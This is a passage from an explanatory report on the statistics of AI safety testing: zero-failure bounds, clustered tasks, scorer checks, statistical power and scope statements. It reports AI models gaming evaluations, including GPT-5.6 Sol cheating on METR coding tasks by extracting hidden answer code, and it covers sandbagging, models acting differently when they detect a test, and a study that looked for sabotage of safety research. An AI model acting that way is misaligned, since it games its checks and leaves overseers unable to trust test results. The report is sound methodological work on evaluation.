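The effective sample size is the number of trials divided by the design effect. If the firm assumes a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9, and its 600 tasks provide as much information as about 316 independent ones.

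The correction can be large. Miller compared ordinary standard errors with ones that allow for related questions, using results from Anthropic models. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the standard error became three times as large. On MGSM, which has 250 school maths problems in ten languages each, it became 1.88 times as large. MGSM has groups of ten, like the firm's test, so the increase implies a correlation of about 0.28 (1.88² ≈ 1 + 9 × 0.28). Wrongful disclosures may cluster differently from wrong answers in maths, but an assumed correlation of 0.1 does not look pessimistic.

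It is tempting to put the effective sample size of 316 into the zero-failure formula, which gives 0.94%. Kaur advises against this, because the formula is meant for a whole number of independent trials and the design effect was derived for the spread of an average. A beta-binomial model handles the grouping directly. It gives each template its own failure rate, and lets those rates vary around the overall rate p by an amount that depends on ρ. With s = (1 − ρ)/ρ, the chance that all m variants of a template are clean is the product of

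1 − s × p/(s + i), for i = 0, 1, …, m − 1

For a correlation of 0.1, s is 9. There are 60 templates, so raising the product to the power of 60 and setting the result equal to 0.05 gives a bound of about 0.7%, or 1,400 disclosures a quarter. With MGSM's correlation of 0.28, the bound would be 1.1%. If all ten variants of a template always behaved alike, the firm would in effect have run 60 tasks, and the bound would be 4.9%.

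The firm can't estimate the correlation from its own test, because a run without failures contains no information about whether failures come in groups. The firm has to use a value from a similar test that did produce failures, perhaps one of an earlier version of the agent, or report the bound for several possible values. Kaur asks for both the exact bound for independent trials and one adjusted for grouping. Miller asks for the number of groups to be reported alongside the number of questions.

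The grouping also affects how the firm should spend money on further tests. Suppose it can afford another 600 tasks, all are clean, and the correlation is 0.1. Ten more variants of each existing template would lower the bound to 0.46%, while sixty new templates with ten variants each would lower it to 0.36%.

### Reaching rarer events

Few firms can run 60,000 realistic tasks and check the results, and some harms call for much lower limits. Researchers can support a low limit with fewer trials in several ways, but each requires an assumption that a plain count does not.

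**Stopping early.** In a sequential test, testers check results as they come in and stop as soon as a rule they fixed beforehand lets them decide. In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi count a capability as absent if the system succeeds less often than a stated threshold, and they test that hypothesis. When the capability really is absent, their sequential test needs up to 40% fewer trials on average than their fixed test, with the same guarantees. It still assumes independent trials. It also can't bring the e-mail firm below about 60,000 clean tasks, because an agent exactly at the limit would pass any shorter clean run more than 5% of the time. The saving is relative to longer tests, such as those that tolerate a few failures. They also applied their methods to published data and found that several widely cited findings of "no dangerous capability"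 had too few trials for the thresholds implied by the accompanying policy claims.

**Testing for many capabilities.** The same paper gives corrections for testing several capabilities at once, which raise the number of trials needed. Suppose a developer tests ten capabilities separately and declares each one absent if its test is clean. If all ten rates were at their limits and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false declaration would be 40% (1 − 0.95^10). The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted 5% error by ten, so for a limit of 1 in 20,000, each capability would need about 106,000 clean trials. The Simes correction is less strict but relies on assumptions about how the results are related. The developer needs no correction if it makes a single claim, that all ten rates are below their limits, and makes it only when every test is clean. This is because a system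 over the limit on even one capability would pass every test at most 5% of the time.

**Forecasting from a small test.** A request that gets a harmless answer today may get a harmful one on the thousandth attempt. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the probability of a harmful output for every request in a small test set, then use the ten highest values to predict how dangerous the worst request in a large set will be. They transform these values so that they should lie close to a straight line when plotted against their rarity, and extend the line. The forecast assumes that the pattern continues beyond the test set and that requests in real use come from the same source as those in the test.

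A test of this method used requests for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, forecasting from sets of 100 to 1,000 requests to sets of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast for the worst request was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If both figures describe the same forecasts, those that missed by more than a factor of ten were off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. These large misses concern very small probabilities, since the average absolute error was below 0.02. The forecast was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the requests instead of just the most dangerous ones.

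In most of these experiments, Jones and colleagues measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which is quick to calculate but misses every other way of giving the same instructions. In a smaller experiment with full answers, they predicted whether the worst request would succeed more than half the time, and were right in 75% of cases. They never forecast for a set more than a thousand times larger than the test set. The e-mail firm's jump from 600 tasks to 200,000 is within that range. To use the method, though, the firm would need to repeat each task many times and find at least ten tasks with a measurable chance of disclosure, because the method fits a line to those chances.

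Testers who deliberately make failures more common can estimate the real failure rate only if they know exactly how much more common they have made them. Angell and colleagues alter a model's internal activations to make harmful answers more likely, then sample from the altered model. They weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. If the altered model is a thousand times as likely as the original to write a particular harmful answer, that answer counts as a thousandth of a failure. This is importance sampling, a standard method for estimating the probability of rare events.

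Angell and colleagues compared their method's estimates with those from 10,000 ordinary samples per request. The method reached similar estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. The comparison is weakest for rare outputs, where the method would be most useful, because even 10,000 samples give a rough estimate (10 harmful answers would give an interval of 0.05% to 0.18%) and the comparison left out requests for which ordinary sampling had found no harmful answer. The method also needs access to the model's weights, which a firm that rents its agent from a developer won't have, and relies on an AI grader that can make mistakes. The experiments used small open models and single exchanges, not agents at work.

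They also found that a precise estimate for one wording may be of little use for another. For one request about spreading xenophobia, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Microsoft's Phi-4 was about one in a million. A paraphrase raised it to 19%. Decision-makers need the average rate over the wordings people use, and estimating it requires sampling wordings as well as answers.

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, target the inputs instead. "Five nines" means 99.999% reliability, or one failure in 100,000, which would take about 300,000 runs without a failure to show directly. They used school maths problems written as templates with changeable details. A small share of the possible inputs caused most of the failures, so they had a program learn where failures were concentrated and sample more heavily there. On three models, this reduced the number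 of runs needed by a factor of up to 156 compared with uniform sampling. This best case depended on failures following a pattern that the program could learn, and the estimate would miss any region of failures that the program never sampled. The e-mail firm's templates have the right form for this method, but the agent has not yet made any disclosures for the program to learn from.

### When the scoring rule matters more than the sample

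Every calculation so far treats the number of failures as fixed, but that number depends on the scoring rule. A stricter grader that also flags borderline answers will find a higher failure rate in the same model. This difference can be much larger than the sampling error.

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that a model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR used more than 100 coding tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a day. METR detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. By cheating, METR means exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted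 hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. The estimate depended on what METR did with such attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

Under the standard rule, the upper end of the interval is eight times the lower end, but the choice of scoring rule can change the estimate by a factor of more than twenty. None of the rules is obviously right. A model that cheated might have been able to do the task honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure can understate its ability. Counting it as a success gives the model credit for work it avoided. Leaving out attempts with cheating removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter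 most for the estimate, and it assumes the remaining attempts are typical. METR also suspects that the wording of the instructions affects how often models cheat.

METR published all three figures, identified its standard rule, and said it considered none of them a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, but it based that conclusion on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in capabilities. A reader who saw only "11.3 hours (5 to 40)" would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

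Wilson and colleagues show the same effect with a far larger sample. They reanalysed tests in which a language model ranked equally qualified job applicants, and compared how often white and Black men reached the top 50. Under a common legal rule of thumb, a result is discriminatory if one group's selection rate is less than 80% of the other's. By that rule, 55% of the rankings were discriminatory, with a 95% interval of 54.1% to 56.7%. They then lowered the threshold to two-thirds, because a split of 20 to 30 is the smallest that is statistically significant among 50 applicants. The share fell to 21%, with an interval of 19.7% to 21.8%. Both intervals are narrow, but they are far apart. Wilson and colleagues suggest reporting the whole range, from about 20% to 57%, so that readers can see how much the result depends on an unsettled definition.

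The e-mail firm could face such a choice. Suppose that in three of the 600 tasks the agent had sent a confidential file to an outsider's address, but the message bounced because the address did not exist. Counting only delivered messages gives no failures and a bound of 0.5%, while counting attempts too gives three failures and a bound of 1.3%, again assuming independent tasks. The firm should choose the rule for its main claim before the test and report the other count beside it. If the two counts would lead to different decisions, the decision-maker needs to know that before reading either bound.

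In the example as it stands, nothing bounced and both counts are zero. The firm can record the result like this:

"The agent made no wrongful disclosures in 600 simulated tasks (60 templates with 10 variants each). We counted tasks, and would have counted attempted disclosures separately. The one-sided 95% upper bound is 0.5% of tasks if all tasks were independent, and 0.7% if variants of a template had a correlation of 0.1, which we assumed and could not measure. At 200,000 tasks a quarter, that means up to about 1,000 or 1,400 disclosures, compared with our limit of 10. The bounds apply only to tasks like the simulated ones and to disclosures our checks would have detected."

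## Judging whether the test could have found the failure

The firm ends its record with the condition that its bounds apply only to disclosures its checks would have detected. A null result is evidence that a failure is absent only to the extent that the test would probably have detected it. A mousetrap with a rusted spring, for example, will be empty whether or not the house has mice, so finding it empty is no evidence that the house has none.

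### The likelihood ratio of a clean run

For a test without failures, Kaur writes the likelihood ratio as

[(1 − q1)/(1 − q0)]^n

where n is the number of independent trials. The detection rate q1 is the chance that a single trial of an unsafe system reveals a failure, and q0 is the same chance for an acceptable system. The expression divides the chance that an unsafe system gets through the whole test clean by the chance that an acceptable one does. The closer the ratio is to 0, the stronger the evidence that the system is acceptable.

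Suppose for now that the e-mail firm's checks catch every wrongful disclosure, so that the detection rates equal the failure rates. An acceptable agent is one that just meets the limit of 1 in 20,000. The firm must also define an unsafe agent. If it chooses one that makes a wrongful disclosure in 1 task in 200, that agent would complete 600 tasks without one 4.9% of the time, while an acceptable agent would do so 97% of the time. The ratio of the first probability to the second is 0.05, which meets the firm's requirement of at most 0.1. If the agent was initially 50% likely to be unsafe, 600 tasks without a wrongful disclosure lower that probability to about 5%.

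If the firm means an agent with a disclosure rate of 1 in 2,000, the same clean run gives a ratio of 0.76, and the probability that the firm has such an agent falls only to 43%. The run is almost no evidence against an agent that would make about 100 disclosures a quarter, ten times what the firm would accept. The 600 tasks meet the requirement only for rates of about 1 in 257 or higher. The firm has good evidence that its agent is not extremely leaky, but very little evidence about whether it is several times over the limit.

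Even the 0.05 assumes that the tasks are independent. If results on the ten variants of each template have a correlation of 0.1, an agent with a failure rate of 1 in 200 would pass 12% of the time. That raises the ratio to 0.12, so the firm narrowly misses its requirement.

The detection rates describe the whole test procedure, including the prompts, the testers' skill and the scoring rule, so testers can change the rates without changing the model. Kaur illustrates this with invented figures for attack campaigns by skilled testers. If a campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones, one failed campaign gives a ratio of 0.11 and two give 0.012. If it succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 85% of acceptable ones, five failed campaigns give only 0.13. A report therefore needs to state how often an attack succeeds against acceptable models as well as unsafe ones.

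### Checking the scorer with planted failures

The firm can use a positive control, a case known to contain the failure, to find out whether its checks catch every disclosure. Suppose the testers write 60 wrongful disclosures into copies of the test transcripts and run the automatic scorer on them. The scorer catches 36, or 60%.

Each detection rate is now 60% of the corresponding failure rate. For an agent with a failure rate of 1 in 200, q1 falls from 0.5% to 0.3%, and the ratio for the clean run rises from 0.05 to about 0.17. The firm no longer meets its requirement, although no new task has gone wrong. The upper bound also rises from 0.5% to about 0.8% of tasks, because the scorer would have missed some disclosures.

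Sixty planted cases give only a rough estimate of the scorer's detection rate, with an exact 95% interval of 47% to 72%. That puts the ratio between 0.25 and 0.12, so the firm falls short even at the favourable end. It could run more tasks, but with this scorer it would need 775 clean ones. It would do better to improve the scorer and rerun it on the 600 transcripts it already has, which may contain disclosures the first version missed. The firm would have to test the improved scorer on new planted cases, because it will have tuned the scorer on the old ones. The improved scorer would have to catch at least 47 of 60.

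Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build reference models known to have a dangerous capability, which could serve as positive controls for a whole testing procedure. Almost no laboratories report how often the procedure detects the capability in these models.

One null result shows how hard it is to measure what a scorer misses. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) had four models act as research assistants in a simulated AI company and looked for attempts to sabotage safety research. An AI grader flagged a small share of the transcripts. People read some of the flagged transcripts, and all the ones they read were false alarms, usually because the model had given a reasonable justification for doing less than it could. The team reported no confirmed sabotage.

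Reading flagged transcripts is good for finding false alarms, but it can't reveal sabotage in the transcripts the grader passed. Souly and colleagues note that they found it hard to tune the grader without any confirmed sabotage. Planting sabotage in some transcripts would be one way to supply known examples. Two of the four models also frequently refused the research tasks, and a model that refuses a task has no opportunity to sabotage it. Readers weighing the null result should therefore ask in how many runs a model had that opportunity.

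Planted failures are also limited to those testers can think of. If the firm's 60 cases all show the agent sending a whole client file to a stranger, but the agent's real mistakes would be leaving a client's name in a forwarded thread, even 60% is too high an estimate of how often the test would catch them.

### Low statistical power and the laboratory trial

A test can also miss a real difference because it has too few trials. Statistical power is the chance that a test detects a difference of a stated size if the difference exists. Kaur calculated the power of eight public sets of safety prompts to detect a fall in a model's harm rate from 1% to 0.5%. The power ranged from 14.9% for the smallest set to 59.3% for the largest. Researchers usually aim for at least 80%. With the smallest set, a developer that had halved the rate would find no significant difference about 85% of the time.

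People most often misread this kind of null result when it concerns a danger they have been arguing about. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether AI helps beginners with laboratory work that someone could misuse. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience spent up to eight weeks on five tasks that together model how to produce a virus from a known genetic sequence, without being taught the techniques. The researchers randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

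The researchers registered the main outcome in advance as completing the three core tasks. In the group with AI, 4 of 77 people did so (5.2%), compared with 5 of 76 in the other group (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant.

The trial had little power because the work was harder than expected. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. Given the rate they saw without AI, they calculate that the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completion and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

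These figures give a likelihood ratio for the null result. If AI doubled the odds, the trial would still have found no significant difference 64% of the time. If AI made no difference, the trial would have found no significant difference about 95% of the time, assuming the usual 5% rate of false alarms. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a ratio of about 0.67, so a report of "no significant difference" hardly counts against a doubling. Against a tripling, the ratio is 0.28, which is moderate evidence but does not meet even the e-mail firm's requirement of 0.1.

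A decision-maker can learn more from an estimate with an interval than from whether the result was significant. For the main outcome, people with AI were 0.79 times as likely to succeed as people without it, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues then pooled the data from all five tasks, an analysis they chose after seeing how few people had finished. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, which fits the published figures well, there is about a 13% chance that the true factor is above 2.

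Other results from the trial also suggest that AI helped somewhat. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the people with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without it, a difference just short of statistical significance. When the researchers divided the work into 22 steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

The trial supports a statement such as "We did not detect an effect of mid-2025 models on whether novices completed the core tasks. Our best estimate for a typical task is 1.4 times as many successes with AI, and the data are compatible with anything from a quarter fewer to 2.6 times as many." It does not support "AI gives novices no help in the laboratory". It also does not establish that AI helps, because the interval includes 1 (no effect).

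A team that wants to claim there is no important difference should state before the trial how large a difference would matter, then check whether the interval excludes it. Here the pooled result could give some reassurance to a government that would act only on a tripling, but not to one that would act on a doubling.

### Weak elicitation and deliberate underperformance

That trial measured how much help novices managed to get from the models, and more participants would have narrowed the interval without changing what was measured. About 40% of the participants with AI never uploaded an image for it to analyse, and those who used it more were not detectably more successful at growing cells. Hong and colleagues warn against using the result as an estimate of the worst case, in which people have better tools or know how to get more out of a model.

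The same test can understate one model's ability far more than another's. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well models can tell tests from real use. They showed models transcripts of both kinds and asked questions such as whether the exchange was an evaluation. They scored the answers with AUROC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. A score of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. An earlier study had used one fixed set of questions, chosen because it worked well on a single model. That set understated ability by up to 0.08 compared with questions chosen separately for each model. All twelve models in the main study scored between 0.76 and 0.89, so poorly chosen questions could account for more than half of the difference between the best and the worst.

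Testers can check their elicitation by increasing the effort and seeing whether the score still rises. Li and colleagues found that adding questions stopped helping after about five to seven. A plateau shows that more of the same effort won't help, but a different kind of effort still might. For example, better tools raised GPT-4 Turbo's score on buffer overflows, and repeating the original test would not have.

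A model may also score low deliberately. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) found that prompting was an unreliable check for this. Training on the task brought out full performance, but it sometimes also raised the scores of models that had not been underperforming on purpose. For a decision about capability, the higher score matters whatever the reason for the lower one.

### Evaluation awareness

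A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than it would in use, which is the concern for anyone relying on a clean result. It may also behave worse, as Li and colleagues point out, because nothing it does in a simulation has consequences. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) argues for distinguishing between recognising a test, saying so and acting on it. Researchers have measured all three, and the rate of one is a poor guide to the others.

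The scores of 0.76 to 0.89 measure recognition when the model is asked. Li and colleagues compared model families from three companies, and the newest model in each family scored highest. They treat the score as an upper limit on awareness, because a model that can't tell the difference when asked is unlikely to notice it unprompted. This assumes that the model answers honestly. A low score is more useful to an evaluator than a high one, because a high score doesn't show whether the model would think about the question on its own or act differently if it did.

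How often models mention being tested depends heavily on the situation. In the simulated research company, a preview of Claude Opus 4.5 raised the possibility in 17.1% of cases when it reasoned before answering and 12.7% when it did not. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 36.3% and 26.5%. By contrast, *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026), which did not study high-stakes sabotage, reports rates below 5% in every condition for 11 of 15 models.

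If a model doesn't mention being tested, that is only weak evidence that it hasn't detected the test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) examined six open models with readable internal activations. In every model, a pattern in the activations distinguished test prompts from real ones, with an AUROC above 0.7. Yet a grader found no sign of awareness in at least 93.9% of each model's answers. The internal signal also barely predicted which prompts would lead a model to mention a test, with a correlation below 0.19.

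One rate in the sabotage study is a null result that needs this kind of scrutiny. Souly and colleagues never saw GPT-5 mention being tested. But they could not read its reasoning, and it writes little when it uses tools, so they were far less likely to see such a remark if it made one.

Evidence is mixed on whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. According to *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness*, earlier studies link spontaneous mentions of testing to more refusals and inflated safety scores. Experiments that alter a model's internal representation of being tested also change how often it complies with harmful requests. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found only a weak connection in open models between detecting a test and behaving differently, though it studied the behaviour in depth in just one model. OpenAI's comparison of tests with real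 use, mentioned earlier, went against the usual worry that models behave better in tests.

For the e-mail firm, it matters a great deal whether an agent would recognise single tasks or the whole test. Suppose the scorer is perfect, and an unsafe agent has a disclosure rate of 1 in 200 but discloses nothing whenever it recognises a test.

- If it has an even chance of recognising each task, independently of the others, the ratio for 600 clean tasks rises from 0.05 to 0.23. The firm can make up for this with a longer test.
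- If it has an even chance of recognising the whole test, from something that all the tasks share, it will pass at least half the time however long the test is. The ratio for 600 tasks is 0.54, and no number of further tasks can bring it below 0.5.

Kaur makes the second point in general terms. If a model adopts a single policy once it infers that it is being tested, all the trials depend on that inference, which limits how much they can show together.

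So a larger test of the same kind would not help, and evaluators have tried two other checks. One is to make the test more realistic and measure whether that worked. Souly and colleagues rebuilt the tools and message formats of a real coding assistant, ran ordinary tasks through this simulation, and asked models to pick out the simulated transcript from a pair. The best model was right 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Models could still pick out the sabotage scenarios, often because the stakes were unusually high. This may be unavoidable, but it matters less if real tasks with such high stakes would make a model equally suspicious, because its behaviour in the test would then still resemble its behaviour in use.

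The other check is to suppress the model's internal signal of being tested and see whether its behaviour changes. Hua et al. (2026), in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed*, tried this on a model they had trained to format its code differently in tests. Suppressing the signal made it behave in tests as it did in use. Because they had created the difference, they knew what the check should find, so the experiment served as a positive control. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes a similar intervention on Claude Sonnet 4.5. When Anthropic suppressed some features associated with fake or suspicious content, the model mentioned tests less and misbehaved more. Its better behaviour in the unaltered test evidently depended partly on those features.

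This check requires access to the model's internals, which outside evaluators often lack. Strong interventions can also damage the model. In Heidari and colleagues' experiments, one model began returning empty answers, and an evaluator could easily mistake these for good behaviour.

If neither check is possible, evaluators can decline to draw a conclusion. Heidari and colleagues cite a case where an outside evaluator refused to give an assessment of a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results would have been unreliable.

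### When tests thin out at the dangerous end

All these checks concern one test of one system, but developers test a series of increasingly capable models and hope to notice when one crosses a danger threshold. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) presents a theoretical model of how this testing could fail to detect that a model has crossed the threshold.

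They put danger on a single scale, here from 0 to 10, and give the tests a sensitivity at each level. The chance that every test misses the crossing is

exp(−total sensitivity between the threshold and the system's actual level)

In the paper's illustration, the threshold is 5 and the systems eventually reach 10. The published results imply a sensitivity of 0.5 per level in the weaker of the two programmes. Over the five levels above the threshold, that adds up to 2.5, so the chance of missing the crossing altogether is e^(−2.5), or about 8%. In a second case, sensitivity falls to 0.1 above level 6, as might happen if evaluators lacked the resources to build harder tests. The total is then 0.5 + 4 × 0.1 = 0.9, and the chance of a miss rises to about 41%.

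The stronger programme starts with four times the sensitivity. With the same drop above level 6, it has about a 9% chance of missing the crossing, because it has a good chance of catching it just past the threshold. If the threshold lies where testing is already sparse, both programmes miss the crossing more than 80% of the time.

Bova and colleagues chose the numbers for illustration, and their model allows no false alarms and ranks every danger on one scale, so 41% is not an estimate for a real developer. The model is still useful for checking a programme's design, because a developer can run many tests and get a long series of null results when hardly any of those tests would respond to a system above the threshold.

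### Can a test support a claim of absence at all?

Barnett and Thiergart say tests cannot put an upper bound on what a system can do. Kaur says a clean run can be strong evidence of safety when the failure being tested for is common, but not when it is rare. Much of the apparent conflict arises because they mean different things by "absence".

Barnett and Thiergart ask whether any method could get an AI system to do a given thing. They argue that testers have no principled way to know whether they have brought out everything a system can do. For instance, a system with only part of a skill might pick up the rest from material it receives during a task.

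Kaur asks how often a failure occurs under a fixed procedure and scoring rule. In one example, a tester runs 520 prompts, and an unsafe model causes harm on 1% of prompts while an acceptable one does so on 0.5%. A run without harm is only 0.07 times as likely from the unsafe model as from the acceptable one, so it is good evidence that the model is acceptable. Clean runs are weaker evidence when failures are rare. Even with 100,000 independent prompts, a clean run cannot halve the odds that the model is unsafe if the unsafe rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000 and the acceptable rate is half of that. In such cases, Kaur recommends that developers look for other kinds of evidence instead of asking for larger benchmarks.

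The two papers largely agree on each other's question. Kaur accepts that when the question is whether a model could produce a rare output under any procedure, a null result has a ratio of about 1, however many prompts were used. Barnett and Thiergart accept that a score on some questions from a set predicts the score on others from the same set.

Kaur goes too far in one respect, in presenting a clean run as stronger evidence than a single failure when failures are common. In the example with 520 prompts, a single harmful answer gives a ratio of 0.15, which is also evidence that the model is acceptable, because an unsafe model would have produced about five. The comparison is correct, but both results support the same conclusion, and readers could easily think that a clean run can outweigh proof of a failure.

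They disagree mainly about whether anyone can know the detection rate when the danger comes from a determined attacker or from the system itself. Kaur would measure it on a reference model known to have the capability. Barnett and Thiergart accept a similar argument for misuse in principle. If evaluators are better than attackers at bringing out dangerous capabilities, their failure to find one is reassuring. Evaluators can gain that advantage by working with versions without safety training, or by training a model for the dangerous task, as long as attackers cannot steal the model and do the same. Barnett and Thiergart think that evaluators could probably outdo amateurs this way, but perhaps not states, and that current evaluations fall short of the standard. They reject the argument for a misaligned system acting on its own, because it might use abilities that no tester had found.

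The disagreement can change the ratio substantially. In Kaur's illustration, two failed campaigns with a 90% detection rate for unsafe models gave a ratio of 0.012. If the capability is harder to bring out in the tested model than in the reference model, and the true detection rate is 30%, the same two failures give a ratio of 0.60. Kaur concedes that the reference model's suitability is an assumption, and that evaluation awareness would make the measured detection rate too high.

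Barnett and Thiergart therefore have the stronger argument about systems that may be hiding what they can do, because no reference model is known to hide it in the same way. Their general denial is too strong for misuse. No test could show that nobody can make the agent disclose a client's file, but the e-mail firm could support a claim that specifies how much effort the testers made: "Two independent teams, each with four weeks and full access to the agent's tools, could not make it disclose a file, and the same procedure succeeded in nine of ten campaigns against an agent that we knew to be vulnerable." To support its original claim, about accidents in ordinary work, the firm needs Kaur's arithmetic and a scorer that catches more than 36 of 60.

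## Stating where the finding holds

Even if its scorer caught every planted case, the e-mail firm would only have a finding about simulated tasks, and its decision is about real ones. A scope statement shows this difference by stating the system version, users, conditions and period that a claim covers. When a report leaves one of these out, readers tend to assume that the result holds wherever they need it to.

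### One model, two scores on the same day

On 3 September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra received two scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, on the same set of games in ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games that players must work out without instructions. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, reports both scores.

The difference came from the harness, the software that shows the game to the model and carries out its moves. With the Standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to carry forward. With the Provider Adapter, it also keeps its hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and the software condenses conversations that grow too long. The two scores also came from different reasoning settings, but that explains almost none of the gap. At the highest setting, Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 98.6%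 with the Provider Adapter.

ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models under the same minimal conditions, and the adapter to see how well a model does with the features its developer built for it, so neither figure is the true score. Someone choosing between Astra and a competitor's model would start with the Standard score, while someone who already uses OpenAI's own tools would learn more from the adapter score.

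According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, without mentioning that the scores came from different harnesses. Sol's 7.8% came from the Standard harness. The technology news site admits that its own launch coverage made the same mistake. Astra's score was 8 times as high as Sol's when both used the Standard harness, compared with nearly 13 times in the mismatched comparison.

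OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% when OpenAI changed the harness to let the model keep its reasoning and to condense long conversations instead of cutting them off. OpenAI recommends that people who compare models use the settings of its own products. That makes sense for a reader who wants to know what OpenAI's customers get, but it also raises OpenAI's scores.

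### The parts of a scope statement

Harness settings are one of seven things that a scope statement should cover.

| Part | What to state | What a reader may infer without it |
|---|---|---|
| Version | The exact model and the version of the software around it | Next month's update has passed the test too, because it has the same name. |
| Tools and settings | Tools, memory, reasoning effort, number of attempts and spending limits | The score is a fixed property of the model. |
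| Safeguards | Which filters and refusal training were active | A model that refused to help does not know how to. |
| Users or attackers | Who they were, what they knew, and how much time and money they had | Nobody can do what two testers failed to do in an afternoon. |
| Task population | Where the tasks came from and how the testers chose them | The tasks are a fair sample of real work. |
| Language | The languages of the requests and documents | A result in English holds in Polish. |
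| Dates | When the test ran and which period the claim covers | The result describes the system as it is today. |

The failure rate in an adversarial test depends on the attackers' budget, which is easy to forget because it isn't a property of the system. Palia and colleagues therefore treat such a result as evidence about the search the testers carried out, which doesn't cover everything an attacker might try.

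Tests with and without safeguards measure different things. A test without safeguards shows what someone could do with the model after stealing it or getting past its safeguards, while a test with them shows whether they work. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, found that most developers reported only one of the two.

To show why knowledge and compliance both matter, Bowen and colleagues asked four models multiple-choice questions about dangerous chemistry that were too mild to trigger refusals. They then rewrote the questions as requests from someone trying to build a weapon. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both answered 70–75% of the knowledge questions correctly, but GPT-4o complied with 50% of the dangerous requests and o1 with fewer than 15%. A reader who saw only the knowledge scores would think these two models equally dangerous, while one who saw only the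 compliance rates would think o1 much like Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. Gemini also complied with fewer than 15% of the requests but answered only 45% of the knowledge questions correctly, so a thief who could remove the safeguards would get more out of o1.

### A comparison that stops at cyber

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download the model and remove many of its safeguards. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how far such open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones at hacking. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at 4 to 7 months.

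The post states its test conditions. Models had five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, with up to 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments that models process) per attempt. They also attacked a simulated company network ten times, with up to 100 million tokens per run. The network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts, so the results do not show how a model would fare against a well-defended company. AISI also says that it probably underestimates the open models' abilities slightly, because it made no special effort to bring them out.

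The post says that "inferences to other capabilities cannot be drawn". Although a model that is good at hacking is often good at other things, the lag varied even between the two kinds of hacking test. GLM-5.2, the strongest open model at the time, was about 4 months behind on the short tasks and nearly 7 on the network. DeepSeek V4-Pro was 5 months behind on the short tasks. On the network it did worse than a closed model that was released 7 months earlier and had not been at the frontier, so its lag there was presumably longer than the headline range. If the lag varies this much within one field, there is little reason to expect the same figure to hold in biology.

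### From the measured task to the property of interest

A scope statement should also spell out two inferences that readers make. They use results on the tested task to judge the property that the decision is about, and they use behavior under test conditions to predict behavior in real use.

Batalis gives an example of the first from biology. A model may be good at spotting errors that testers have added to published laboratory protocols. This is not direct evidence that it can help someone whose experiment has failed, although the skills may overlap. In a failed experiment, the protocol may be correct, and the cause may be a spoiled chemical or an unsteady hand that the user doesn't think to mention.

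Multiple-choice questions can mislead in a similar way. In another example from Batalis, someone who doesn't know the capital of Laos can still choose Vientiane by ruling out London, Paris and Rome.

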